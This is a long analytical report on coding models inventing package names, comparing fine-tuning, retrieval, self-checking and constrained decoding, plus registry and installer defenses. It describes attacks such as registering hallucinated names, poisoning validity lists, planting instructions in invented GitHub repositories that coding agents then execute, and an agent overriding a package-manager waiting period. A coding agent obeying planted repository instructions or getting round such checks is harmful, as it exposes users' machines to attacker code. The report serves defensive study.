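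The test therefore shows that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, which matters because users phrase the same request in many ways. It doesn't show how the models would do on new tasks. They may have learned which packages suit these 20 tasks without becoming much better at telling real names from false ones. BOUND's results suggest that some of the gain would carry over to new tasks, since its reduction fell only from 79.9% on training prompts to 65.4% on new ones. But BOUND is a different method, and nobody seems to have tested Adaptive Unlearning on unfamiliar tasks.

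In the paper's example, a question about building a web framework, training pushed the probabilities of two false package names towards zero and those of two valid names, `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`, close to certainty. The model learned to avoid inventing packages for that question, but this might not help with a question about image processing. `wsgiref` is also part of Python's standard library, so nobody needs to install it.

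The method could also make a model's recommendations less varied. Training a model on its own answers tends to narrow what it writes. Spracklen and colleagues use this narrowing deliberately to remove false names, but it might also remove some obscure but genuine packages. They didn't report how many different packages the models recommended before and after training, and the coding tests rarely call for packages outside the standard library, so they probably wouldn't reveal a loss of variety. If variety did fall, the models would have avoided some false names just by keeping to well-known packages.

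### When the attacker's package is on the list

All three methods use a validity list to decide which names are real. Spracklen and colleagues warn that training with their own method will treat a hallucinated name as valid and reinforce it if an attacker registers the name before the developer copies the registry's list.

Suppose a model writes `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` in 8% of its answers to a common question. An attacker registers the name in June, and the model's developer copies PyPI's list, which now includes it, in July. Adaptive Unlearning then raises the probability of `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` and lowers the probabilities of the unregistered names that compete with it. The model might then recommend the attacker's package in most of its answers. Because Spracklen and colleagues use the same list for training and testing, the measured hallucination rate would fall, and neither step would reveal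 the mistake.

Fine-tuning on filtered answers has the same weakness, since the filter would leave the attacker's package in the training data. The damage could also last longer than with a live filter, because the model would keep recommending the name until somebody retrained it, even after PyPI removed the malware. If the name became available again, another attacker could claim it.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend using a copy of the registry audited for such packages. They don't explain how to audit it, and they didn't test the method with a corrupted list. Auditing all of PyPI would be a huge job, but the developer only needs to check the names that the model writes during training, and could give most attention to new or little-used packages.

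A simpler precaution, used by Liu and colleagues, is to count a package as valid only if it had at least one release before the model's training data ended. In the example, this rule would reject `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` if the training data ended before June. The rule is less suitable for assistants that search the web for new packages, and it fails if an attacker registered the name earlier, perhaps after seeing an older model invent it.

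An even older list would give more protection. By default, garak, a tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, checks Python packages against a PyPI list from 9 December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Few attackers could have been registering package names made up by chatbots by then. But training with a list that old would also suppress legitimate packages published since.

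In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Spracklen also proposed combining retrieval and curated package lists with fine-tuning on "known good responses" and "known good packages". A curated list could be more selective than one audited only for malware, because it could also exclude packages that are simply the wrong ones, like some of those that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged. However, the model would learn to favour whatever packages the list's maintainer had approved.

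### What model developers have disclosed

None of these papers describes training that a company has applied to a commercial model to reduce package hallucination. Spracklen and colleagues reported their 2024 findings to model providers including OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI. All of them replied that they would consider the research for future models, but the paper mentions no commitment to a particular method or date.

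Developers do publish results on hallucination in general. For example, *LLM Ghostbusters* cites OpenAI's report of a 45% to 80% improvement on factuality tests for GPT-5. A model that is better at general facts may also invent fewer packages, but these tests don't measure that. Churilov's April 2026 results are more direct evidence, finding that about 5% of the package mentions by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 were false. If OpenAI and DeepSeek trained these models against the problem, they did not eliminate it.

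It is also unclear how well the published methods would work on models of that size. Spracklen and colleagues could not afford to retrain a frontier model, and people outside the companies can't change the weights of a closed one. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, has about 42 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. BOUND might need little enough compute to try on it, since it trains only a few small corrections, but Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

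## Acting while the model writes: retrieval, self-checking and constrained decoding

Many people who want fewer false package names can't retrain the model they use. They can change the text it is given before it answers, ask it to check its answer, or restrict the tokens it can choose while it writes. The first two methods can be used with closed commercial models, but neither has come close to removing the problem. Restricting the tokens has brought the rate of false names to zero in tests, but it requires more access to the model, and the result is narrower than it appears.

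### Adding real names to the prompt

For each of the 20,000 popular packages, Spracklen and colleagues had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write five questions that the package could help answer. After removing duplicates, they had a retrieval database of 65,000 short statements, each linking a package to a topic. For every new prompt, a program found the five statements closest in meaning and added them to the prompt.

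They tested this on the same two models as their fine-tuning, along with self-checking and a combination of all three methods:

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Both, plus fine-tuning | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Retrieval halved CodeLlama's hallucination rate but cut DeepSeek's by only a quarter. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction when the methods were combined, since it alone had lowered the rate to 2.66% for DeepSeek and 10.27% for CodeLlama.

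Djire and colleagues tried retrieval on their eight small open models. These are the average rates, worked out from their detailed results:

| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

Retrieval lowered the hallucination rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 18. In JavaScript, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. The smallest Gemma model's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or retrieval settings but did not identify one.

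The test probably overstates the benefit of retrieval in the other three languages. A language model wrote the questions from the descriptions of the 1,000 most popular packages in each registry, so a search for relevant packages would often have found the package the question was based on. The models also had to list packages instead of writing code, and could copy the names they had just read.

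Retrieval helped much less when models wrote Rust code. Zheng and colleagues gave three models the five most relevant of the 10,000 most downloaded crates, plus a list of standard-library modules that models often mistake for crates. The hallucination rate fell from 21.92% to 20.0% for DeepSeek and from 19.28% to 18.32% for OpenCoder, and rose slightly for Qwen. This may be partly because some of the false names came from the extraction program misreading correct code, which no prompt could fix.

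Attackers can also exploit retrieval, as Djire and colleagues point out. If a system searches a whole registry, an attacker can publish a package with a description that matches a common question, and the system may then add the malicious package's name to the prompt. A database limited to popular packages would be harder for an attacker to get into.

### Asking the model to check itself

Self-checking works only if a model can recognise false names that it would itself write. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by asking four models whether each name in a random sample of real and false names was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek detected their own false names with more than 75% accuracy. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid.

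The researchers took this as a sign that models have some implicit understanding of their own errors. However, the models did about as well with names that other models had invented. GPT-4 Turbo's precision and recall, two common measures of accuracy, were both 89% for its own names and 91% for the others. It seems to have relied on general knowledge of which packages exist rather than special knowledge of its own mistakes.

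DeepSeek was good at recognising its own false package names, with a recall of 78%, but self-checking reduced its hallucination rate only from 16.14% to 13.04%. The method let the model rewrite its answer up to five times, each time with an instruction not to use the package it had rejected. If DeepSeek had caught 78% of its false names and replaced them with real ones, the rate would have fallen to about 4%. Spracklen and colleagues do not explain the gap. The rewritten answers may have contained new false names, or the false names that DeepSeek repeated most may have been the ones it was least likely to reject.

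A more elaborate version did better on a newer model. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, propose a method they call Chain-of-Confirmation:

1. The model extracts the package names from its own answer.
2. A separate prompt asks whether each package exists in its registry, and the model has to answer yes or no.
3. The model solves the original problem again, using only the packages it has confirmed.

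They tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 20,721 coding questions and compared it with two single instructions:

| Method | Packages named | False names | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1,925 | 146 | 7.48% |
| "Don't recommend packages that can't be found" (paraphrased) | 1,398 | 90 | 6.43% |
| "Avoid recommending packages" (paraphrased) | 809 | 46 | 5.68% |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 3.63% |

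(Going by the counts, the first rate should be 7.58%.)

Chain-of-Confirmation had the lowest rate of false package names, but telling the model to avoid packages left fewer in total, 46 compared with 57. The total matters more than the rate for someone who installs whatever the model suggests. However, that instruction also removed more than half of the real names, while Chain-of-Confirmation removed only about 15%.

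In other studies, the results of self-checking vary with the model. In Zheng and colleagues' study, it lowered the Rust rate by two to three percentage points for all three models. In Djire and colleagues' study, it was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B in all four languages, lowering rates by 10 to 18 points, but it more than doubled the Python rate of the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 12.6% to 26.4%. A small model that can't tell real names from false ones may reject a correct answer when checking it.

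### Choosing the next token differently

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate rule then picks one. Djire and colleagues tested five rules that might favour real package names:

- Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.
- Nudging takes the next words from a second model whenever the main model's confidence is below 40%.
- Contrastive decoding compares the model's probabilities with those of a weaker model and favours tokens that the stronger one rates much more highly.
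- DoLa makes a similar comparison between early and late layers of the same model.
- Active layer-contrastive decoding uses DoLa's comparison only where the model is uncertain.

Suppose a model gives a false name a probability of 35% and a real one 30%, while a weaker model gives them 30% and 10%. Greedy decoding picks the false name. Contrastive decoding divides the stronger model's probability for each name by the weaker model's, which gives about 1.2 for the false name and 3 for the real one, so it picks the real one. The method helps only if the stronger model is also better at telling real packages from false ones. None of the five decoding rules checks names against a list of packages.

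The averages over all eight models and four languages make most of these rules look useless or harmful. Two DeepSeek models are largely responsible:

| Method | All eight models | Without the two DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 17.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Self-checking | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% |
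| Active layer-contrastive decoding | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% |

With DoLa, 83.5% to 91.2% of the packages the smaller DeepSeek model named were false. On the other six models, every method beat ordinary sampling, and nudging did as well as retrieval. Djire and colleagues conclude that these methods do not transfer reliably between model families. They used the same settings for every model, so better tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

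There is reason for some caution about the greedy results. For Llama 3.1 8B and the larger DeepSeek model, the rates under greedy decoding and ordinary sampling are identical to one decimal place in all four languages. That would be very unlikely at a temperature of 1, so the table or the setup may contain a mistake. Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature in Rust.

Nudging also had side effects. It reduced the number of Python packages the models named by 78%, which accounts for part of its benefit. In the full-program tests, 29% of the Rust programs that the larger DeepSeek model wrote under nudging had syntax errors, but ordinary sampling and greedy decoding produced almost none in most models.

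### Measuring whether the answers are still useful

Since a model can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer packages, Djire and colleagues added a usefulness score. They started from the package behind each question and found the real packages with the most similar descriptions. Together these form a reference set of *k* packages, and the score rewards an answer for naming them:

precision = useful packages named ÷ all packages named

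recall = useful packages named ÷ *k*

usefulness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference set has five packages and a model names four. Two of the four are in the set, one is real but unrelated, and one does not exist. The model's precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its usefulness score is about 44%. Its hallucination rate is 25%.

An empty answer contains no false names, so its hallucination rate is zero, the best possible result. Djire and colleagues set its usefulness to zero, the worst possible result, because it contains no useful packages. Reading the two measures together therefore shows when a method reduces hallucination by making the model return empty answers.

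Greedy decoding had the highest average usefulness under every reference set tested, followed by self-checking and nudging. The comparison appears to leave out retrieval. Including it might not have been fair, because the retrieval system and the reference sets both rely on finding packages with relevant descriptions.

The scores were low throughout, averaging 15.5 out of 100 when the reference set was a single package and 4.3 when it had ten. This is partly due to the formula, which gives only 46 to a model that names three packages, all of them in a reference set of ten. The score also depends on descriptions, which may not show that two packages do the same job. It is better for comparing methods than for judging individual answers.

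### Prompts that already contain a false name

All of these methods do much worse when the user's request contains a false name. Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 nonexistent package names each for Python and JavaScript, all invented by other language models, and reused them for Ruby and Rust. They told their eight models to install and use these packages.

With ordinary sampling, the average hallucination rate rose from 29.7% to 73.2%. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 45 percentage points, but in its tables Gemma 3 4B's rate rose by 58 points on average and by 74 in JavaScript, from 14.6% to 88.6%.

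Retrieval and self-checking helped most. One or the other had the lowest hallucination rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but the average rate was still about 59% with retrieval and 60% with self-checking. The best single result was for Gemma 3 4B in Python, where retrieval reduced the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%.

The other decoding methods gave no consistent protection. A name in the prompt makes the model much more likely to repeat it, and these methods only rearrange probabilities that the prompt has already shifted. To reliably stop the model from repeating a false name, a decoding method must check the name against something outside the model.

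### How PackMonitor blocks unlisted names

*PackMonitor*, from a team at Tsinghua University, uses constrained decoding. A registry's list of names is finite at any given time, so a program can work out, at every point in a name, which letters could still lead to a listed package. PackMonitor blocks all the others.

Constrained decoding first has to recognise when the model is writing a package name. A parser follows the answer as it appears and separates ordinary text from code blocks. Inside a code block, it looks for lines that start with `pip install` and treats the rest of the line as one or more package names. The model writes freely everywhere else, because a rule that allowed only package names would make normal sentences and code impossible.

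To check the names, the team converts the registry's list into a deterministic finite automaton, which works like a map of the listed spellings. Each position on the map stands for the letters written so far, and each path from it adds a letter that continues at least one listed name. Some positions mark complete names.

The model writes in tokens, which often contain several letters, so PackMonitor follows each candidate token through the map letter by letter. If the path breaks off, it sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. A space or line break is allowed only after a complete name. The probabilities of the remaining tokens then have to add up to one again:

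new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens

### One name, token by token

Suppose the list contains only three names, `requests`, `requests-oauthlib` and `responses`, and the model is about to write `pip install requests-PLACEHOLDER`.

| Written so far | Model's first choice | Allowed? | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `requests` | Yes | `requests` |
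| `requests` | `-` | Yes, because of `requests-oauthlib` | `-` |
| `requests-` | `PLACEHOLDER` | No | `oauth` |
| `requests-oauth` | `lib` | Yes | `lib` |
| `requests-oauthlib` | Line break | Yes, the name is complete | Line break |

In the third row, suppose the model gives `PLACEHOLDER` a probability of 90%, `oauth` 3% and `o` 1%, with the rest spread over tokens that don't continue any name on the list. Constrained decoding removes every token except `oauth` and `o`, so their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The model also can't end the name at `requests-`, because that is not a package.

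The user ends up with `requests-oauthlib`, a real package for signing in to websites, whatever they had asked for. The model had assigned that name a low probability, but it had already written `requests-` when PackMonitor blocked the false name, so it had to complete a name with that beginning. The real PyPI list would offer more choices at that point, and one of them might be suitable. But once the model has written `pip install`, it has to output a name on the list and can no longer decline to recommend a package.

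### Results and running cost

The Tsinghua team tested five models with HFuzzer, a tool that uses another language model to keep writing new coding tasks likely to produce false names. Each test had 1,000 rounds. The table gives the false share of all recommended packages, in percent:

| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Self-checking | Both | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 6.17 | 0 |
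| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 2.54 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 4.34 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 4.76 | 0 |

PackMonitor permits only names from PyPI, and the test counts names missing from PyPI, so the zero rates follow almost directly from the design and mainly confirm that the software works. The rate was also zero on the prompts from the 2024 study.

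*PackMonitor* reports that its method doesn't reduce hallucinations by making models name fewer packages. Four of the models named 2% to 11% fewer packages with the method, while CodeLlama named 51% more (1,514 instead of 1,004). The paper doesn't discuss this increase, but the method may have turned some false or malformed names into real ones that CodeLlama would not otherwise have recommended.

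PackMonitor did not change any model's HumanEval score. This is weak evidence about the quality of its recommendations, because HumanEval problems rarely call for an install command and PackMonitor acts only on install commands. The team does not appear to have checked whether the packages that replaced the false names suited the task. Djire and colleagues' usefulness score, or a test that runs the finished programs, would help answer that question.

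Answers took only 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer, an increase of 7% to 28%. The paper's text gives a maximum of about 0.3 seconds, but its table shows CodeLlama going from 2.43 to 3.01 seconds. Building the map for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, so the team builds it once and saves it. Loading the saved copy takes 0.08 seconds. Without the saved copy, answers took three to six times as long as normal. A list of 3 million names, closer to the size of npm, would take 21 seconds to build and a quarter of a second to load.

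Access is a bigger obstacle than speed. PackMonitor has to read and change the model's scores for every possible next token before the software picks one. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can do this, but customers of a closed commercial service generally can't, so the provider would have to add the method. The provider would not need to retrain the model, and the added time would probably matter less for a large model, which already takes longer to write each token.

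### What the zero guarantees

PackMonitor guarantees that every complete package name after `pip install` in a code block is on the list, whatever the prompt contains. No amount of training has achieved this. If the prompt includes a false name, PackMonitor should keep it out of the install command unless someone has registered that name.

The guarantee covers only the install command. A model can still invent a package in an import line, a sentence or a requirements file, which lists the packages a project needs. The Tsinghua team says it hasn't tested requirements files, Docker files or coding agents. If the code imports an invented package, forcing the install command to name a real one won't make the program work. An answer that hits its length limit partway through a name could also end with a fragment that isn't a package.

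A package on the list can also be unsafe. If the list includes an attacker's `PLACEHOLDER-NAME`, PackMonitor may make the model slightly more likely to write that name. Suppose a model would write `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` 8% of the time, other false names 12% and genuine packages 80%. If PackMonitor blocks the other false names and their 12% is shared out in proportion, the attacker's package rises to about 9%.

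An older list leaves out newer packages, which is a drawback here just as it is in a filter. The team's copy of PyPI had 706,618 names, so a service still using it in July 2026 would have been unable to recommend at least 150,000 of the packages then available. The model might have named an older package instead, with no sign that newer ones had been left out.

The method is much more useful with a better list. *PackMonitor* accepts a custom one, so a company could load only the packages its security staff have approved. The zero would then mean that no install command in a code block names an unapproved package. That guarantee is worth having, though a model restricted to a few thousand packages would more often have to choose one that doesn't quite suit the task.

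### Agents that look packages up

Many coding agents can search the web or query a registry before they recommend a package, so they don't have to rely on memory. Churilov left such agents out of his 2026 study, noting that retrieval could eliminate their hallucinations. In the available tests, which are small, lookup reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

In an early test published by the security company Trend Micro, Park (2025), *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, gave 100 web-development tasks to eleven models without lookup tools. Park then gave the ten tasks that had produced the most false names to three coding agents, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He connected Cursor to tools for searching the web, reading current documentation and breaking a task into steps. The agents produced roughly half as many false names as the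 models alone, and Cursor produced the fewest, but all three still produced some.

Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate. Park chose them because models had done badly on them, so some improvement was likely by chance. But the tasks were also unusually hard. They demanded libraries from the previous 12 months, and a language model had written them without checking that the libraries it named existed. In one published example, Codex listed four packages that Park couldn't find, and the task required all four. This is closer to the test with false names in the prompt than to an ordinary request.

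Cursor's remaining errors show why web search is a poor substitute for a registry lookup. In one case, it gave the names of JavaScript tools as Python packages. A web search will find pages about those tools, but a PyPI lookup would have shown that no Python packages had those names. None of the three tools Park connected appears to have been a dedicated PyPI lookup.

An agent may also invent a package while trying to fix its own mistake. Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, to build a small web application. When the code failed, the agent recommended installing a package that did not exist. Asking a model directly for a package seems especially risky. Li and Gao found that 8.36% of the Python packages in GPT-4o-mini's answers to ordinary coding questions were false, compared with 37.09% when the prompt asked it to name a single package.

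Raj and Sahu tested a stricter arrangement in 2026, in which a program checks every name and the model has no say in whether to look. Their agent extracts the packages from Llama 3.1 8B's code, looks them up on PyPI and runs the classifier for suspicious packages. If any name fails, the model tries once more at a higher temperature. If that fails too, the task goes to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. They ran it on 300 prompts, about a third of which were meant to trick the model:

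| Stage | Prompts that reached it | Prompts with clean code |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 300 | 186 |
| Second attempt by the same model | 114 | 28 |
| Larger model | 85 | 14 |

(A service limit stopped one prompt from reaching the larger model.)

In total, 228 prompts (76%) ended with code that passed the checks. The true success rate may be a little higher, since the classifier also flags harmless packages. For the other 72 prompts, the agent would warn the user not to install the packages. It can therefore flag an unregistered name even when the model can't find a better one, whereas PackMonitor would have forced the model to pick a listed package.

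The second attempt fixed only a quarter of the failures, and the larger model failed on 84% of the prompts sent on to it from the smaller one. Raj and Sahu suggest falling back to a model from a different family, which might not produce the same false names, but they did not test this.

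## The risk left to users and the checks that cover it

The risk that remains after a model-level fix depends on four quantities:

expected malware installations = *N* × *h* × *m* × *u*

- *N* is the number of requests.
- *h* is the share of answers that contain a hallucinated name.
- *m* is the chance that the name belongs to a malicious package when the user needs it.
- *u* is the chance that the user or agent installs the package and no check stops it.

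Changing the model lowers *h*. Registries can lower *m*, while employers and users can lower *u*.

### A team that makes 10,000 requests

Suppose a team puts 10,000 coding questions to a model like the five that Churilov tested. The table gives a low and a high estimate of how often the team would install malware:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false name | 215 (2.15%) | 339 (3.39%) |
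| Chance that the name has malware behind it | 0.044% (1 in 2,282) | 1.0% (23 in 2,282) |
| Chance of an unchecked installation (assumed) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected malware installations | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| The same after an 88% cut in false names | 0.006 | 0.2 |

The second row uses the registrations that Churilov found about six months after the models invented the names. The low case assumes that the 22 packages he did not inspect are all harmless, and the high case that they are all malicious. Nobody seems to have measured the chance of an unchecked installation, so the 50% is a guess.

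Before the cut, the team would install malware about once in 210,000 requests in the low case and once in 5,900 in the high case. The two cases differ by a factor of 36, mostly because of the 22 uninspected packages. The 88% cut reduces the risk by a factor of about eight, so uncertainty about how many registrations are malicious affects the estimated risk more than the fix does.

Both estimates of *m* are probably somewhat high for the six months Churilov studied. Among the names he had not published, half of the later registrations came more than 89 days after his starting date, and npm has since removed the package known to have carried malware. But attackers could easily become more active, since registering a name is free and Churilov estimates that all his queries cost about $1,160. The 88% is also optimistic for this team, because it comes from a much smaller model tested on reworded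 versions of 20 training tasks.

### Why the risk may fall by less than the rate

Attackers have good reason to choose false names that recur, but the calculation treats every false name as equally attractive to them. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented account for 42% of the false mentions in his data.

Suppose an attacker registers only names from such a group, and a model writes 1,000 false names, 420 of them from the group. A fix then cuts the total to 120, an 88% reduction. If all 120 are from the group, the mentions the attacker can exploit fall by only 71%, from 420 to 120. The published average rates don't show whether this happens.

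So far, there is no sign that people who register hallucinated names prefer the shared ones. People had registered 1 of the 104 shared names (1.0%) and 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%). But these numbers are small, and PyPI's rules block registration of many of the shared names, so attackers may still prefer the shared names that are available.

### Older models and copied names

A fix to a new model doesn't help people who keep using an old one. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it for years, and Churilov warns that the smaller or older Qwen, Mistral and Llama models still in use may have package hallucination rates like those of 2024. If a fifth of a model's answers contained a false package name, the high case above would rise from 1.7 malware installations to about 10. Raj and Sahu add that people who run a model locally can't conveniently ask a stronger hosted model to check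 the local model's recommendations.

A new model also cannot remove false names that people have already copied into code and documentation. The clearest example is `react-codeshift`, which Charlie Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, claimed on npm on 14 January 2026. Nobody had ever published a package under that name, but Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already referred to it. The name appears to combine two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

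Eriksen traced all 237 repositories to one change to one project in October 2025, so they do not represent 237 separate hallucinations. The change added 47 "skills", or files of instructions for coding agents, which a language model had written, apparently without human review. At least two of the files included a command to run `react-codeshift` with npx, a tool that downloads a package and runs it in one step. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies of the project with the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the projects was a major one.

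Eriksen published an empty package named `react-codeshift` and watched the downloads. It got about 74 on the first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and security scanners fetch it. Those downloads usually stop, but `react-codeshift` kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the copied instructions, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from download counts. Retraining the model that wrote the original files would not have changed any of the copies.

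People make the same mistake without a model's help. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes following a database tool's documentation and finding that the package it named did not exist. The unregistered names in companies' llms.txt files posed a similar danger. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* names three of the agents that installed the researchers' test packages. One response came from an agent at a Fortune 500 company, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

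### Invented repositories

Models also invent addresses for things other than packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user asks a coding agent to download a project from GitHub. A GitHub address includes both the owner's name and the project's, but users often remember only the project. The agent then has to supply the owner, and the paper reports that models invented one for 92% of recently popular projects. Most of these projects dated from 2025, so the models had probably seen little about them in training.

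An attacker can create the invented address and put instructions there for the agent to read. If the agent follows them, it may run the attacker's commands on the user's computer. Spira and colleagues call this adversarial HalluSquatting. They tested the whole attack on six coding assistants, using a single project, and it worked in 20% to 65% of trials. They also asked an assistant to install 14 skills from a public marketplace, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials (91%), it tried to install a skill under a name nobody had registered.

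The team kept its harmful instructions on its own machines and published only harmless copies, so the tests don't show whether GitHub or the marketplace would have caught a real attack. In the tests, the problem also occurred outside package registries. BOUND, Adaptive Unlearning and PackMonitor all rely on lists of packages, so there is little reason to expect them to stop a model from inventing a repository's owner. Searching first helped considerably, so Spira and colleagues suggest changing the download tool to require a search before it fetches anything.

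### Waiting periods

A waiting period prevents a package manager from installing any version published in, say, the past seven days. This gives security companies and the registry time to find malware. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks on software packages, eight of which had a window of opportunity shorter than a week.

Many package managers now offer this protection, but few turn it on by default. The current version of pnpm, an alternative to npm, waits one day by default, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. npm has had a similar option since February 2026, but it is off until the user sets it, according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*. Python's three main installers, pip, uv and Poetry, also have the option. Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, waits three days by default. Go had only a proposal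 when *Package managers need to cool down* was last updated, and Rust's version was still experimental.

These settings work best against malicious updates to popular packages, which reach thousands of projects at once and tend to be noticed quickly. A slopsquatted package may have only a handful of users, so its malware could go unnoticed for longer. The attacker also loses little by waiting. By the dates Churilov reports, all 25 registrations he found were at least 38 days old when he checked them in November 2026. A seven-day wait would have blocked these packages only for their first week.

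Age is no help against a package that is simply the wrong one, like the long-established `tabula` that Schipper looked up.

An agent might also turn the protection off. When npm rejects a version because it is too new, it shows an error message that the version probably doesn't exist. An agent could easily treat this as a fault and override the wait with a single command-line option. A delay on the server is harder to bypass. For example, gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, offers an address that holds back new packages for 48 hours, whatever the user's settings.

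### Approved lists

An employer can require all installations to come from an internal registry that contains only packages its staff have approved. A request for `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` would then fail whether or not an attacker had registered it on PyPI. The check doesn't depend on detecting malware or the model's mistake, so it protects against new attacks as well as known ones.

An internal registry of approved packages protects only the people who have to use it. A developer's personal laptop may still connect to PyPI, and some internal registries automatically fetch missing packages from the public one, which bypasses approval. Staff can also approve a bad package, especially if the person requesting it relies on the model that suggested it to explain why the project needs it. Slow approval gives developers more reason to look for a way around it.

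A company that uses both private and public registries also has to stop one from supplying a package meant to come from the other. pnpm can record which registry a package belongs to, so another registry can't substitute a package with the same name and version. This mainly defends against dependency confusion, since a new hallucinated name has no correct registry to record.

### Lockfiles

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, so later installations can reproduce the same set instead of looking for newer versions. This protects other developers on the project and its build servers from unexpected updates. A new entry in the file can also alert a reviewer that somebody has added a package.

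A lockfile doesn't stop the first installation of a hallucinated package. If an agent installs `PLACEHOLDER-NAME`, the package manager adds it to the lockfile, and everyone who installs the project afterwards gets the same malicious version. Being in the lockfile may also let that version bypass a waiting period. Bundler, Ruby's main package manager, exempts versions already in the lockfile so that existing projects continue to work.

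Reviewers also need tools that can read a lockfile correctly. pnpm's lockfile can contain two documents, and pnpm warns that a scanner that reads only the first will report, without an error, that the project has no dependencies and no vulnerabilities.

### Names that registries block

A registry can block the registration of names that models often invent. This protects users of every model, including old ones, and requires nothing from them. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm uses placeholders to prevent outsiders from reclaiming names that once hosted malware.

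Blocking would be most efficient for the 104 shared names. The other 58% of the false mentions in Churilov's data are spread over 2,178 names, and different questions or models would add more. Blocking a name also keeps honest developers from using it, though they might have chosen it for the same reason a model generated it.

Researchers first need a safe way to tell the registry which names to block. When Churilov tried to report his list, npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site directed him to a bug-bounty programme unsuited to this kind of disclosure. A registry could avoid some of this difficulty by finding names in its own logs of failed requests.

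Spira and colleagues propose that platforms register likely false names themselves and redirect users to the real resource. A redirect is more helpful than an error when the intended package is obvious, such as when the false name is the package's import name. It would not work for an invented package with no real counterpart.

### Malware scanners and install scripts

Malware scanners examine a package's code for signs of harmful behaviour or check the package against a database of known threats. Security companies such as Socket, Snyk and Aikido look for malware in packages already on npm. According to pnpm, the registry usually removes compromised versions within hours, but users can install them before anyone detects the problem.

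A malware database can identify only packages that somebody has already reported. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) checked two suspicious packages against a public malware database, which listed neither. They didn't establish that either package was malicious, so this doesn't prove that the database missed an attack.

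Package managers can also stop a package from running code during installation. Version 12 of npm does this by default, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes commands for listing the blocked scripts and allowing trusted ones. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the new version also refuses to install dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses unless the user permits it. This could block installs from some invented repository addresses, but only when npm fetches the code.

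Attackers can bypass the script restriction by putting the malware in the package's ordinary code. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign that published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. The packages needed no install script because the malware ran when a program imported them. It then downloaded a remote-access tool and a data-stealing program. Loupia links the campaign to AI hallucinations because the package names were plausible, but that alone doesn't show that the attackers took the names from a model.

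### Detectors of suspicious names

A detector can check a package's age, author and description as well as whether it exists. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea, but neither shows how well it would catch real attacks.

Hillah and colleagues tested their detector on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. The detector first looks up each imported name on PyPI. If the package exists, it checks for warning signs, such as registration in the past 180 days or an empty author field. It then estimates the probability that the name is a problem. An employer could, for example, send names above 20% to a reviewer and block those above 90%.

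| | PyPI lookup only | Lookup and package details |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 225 | 235 |
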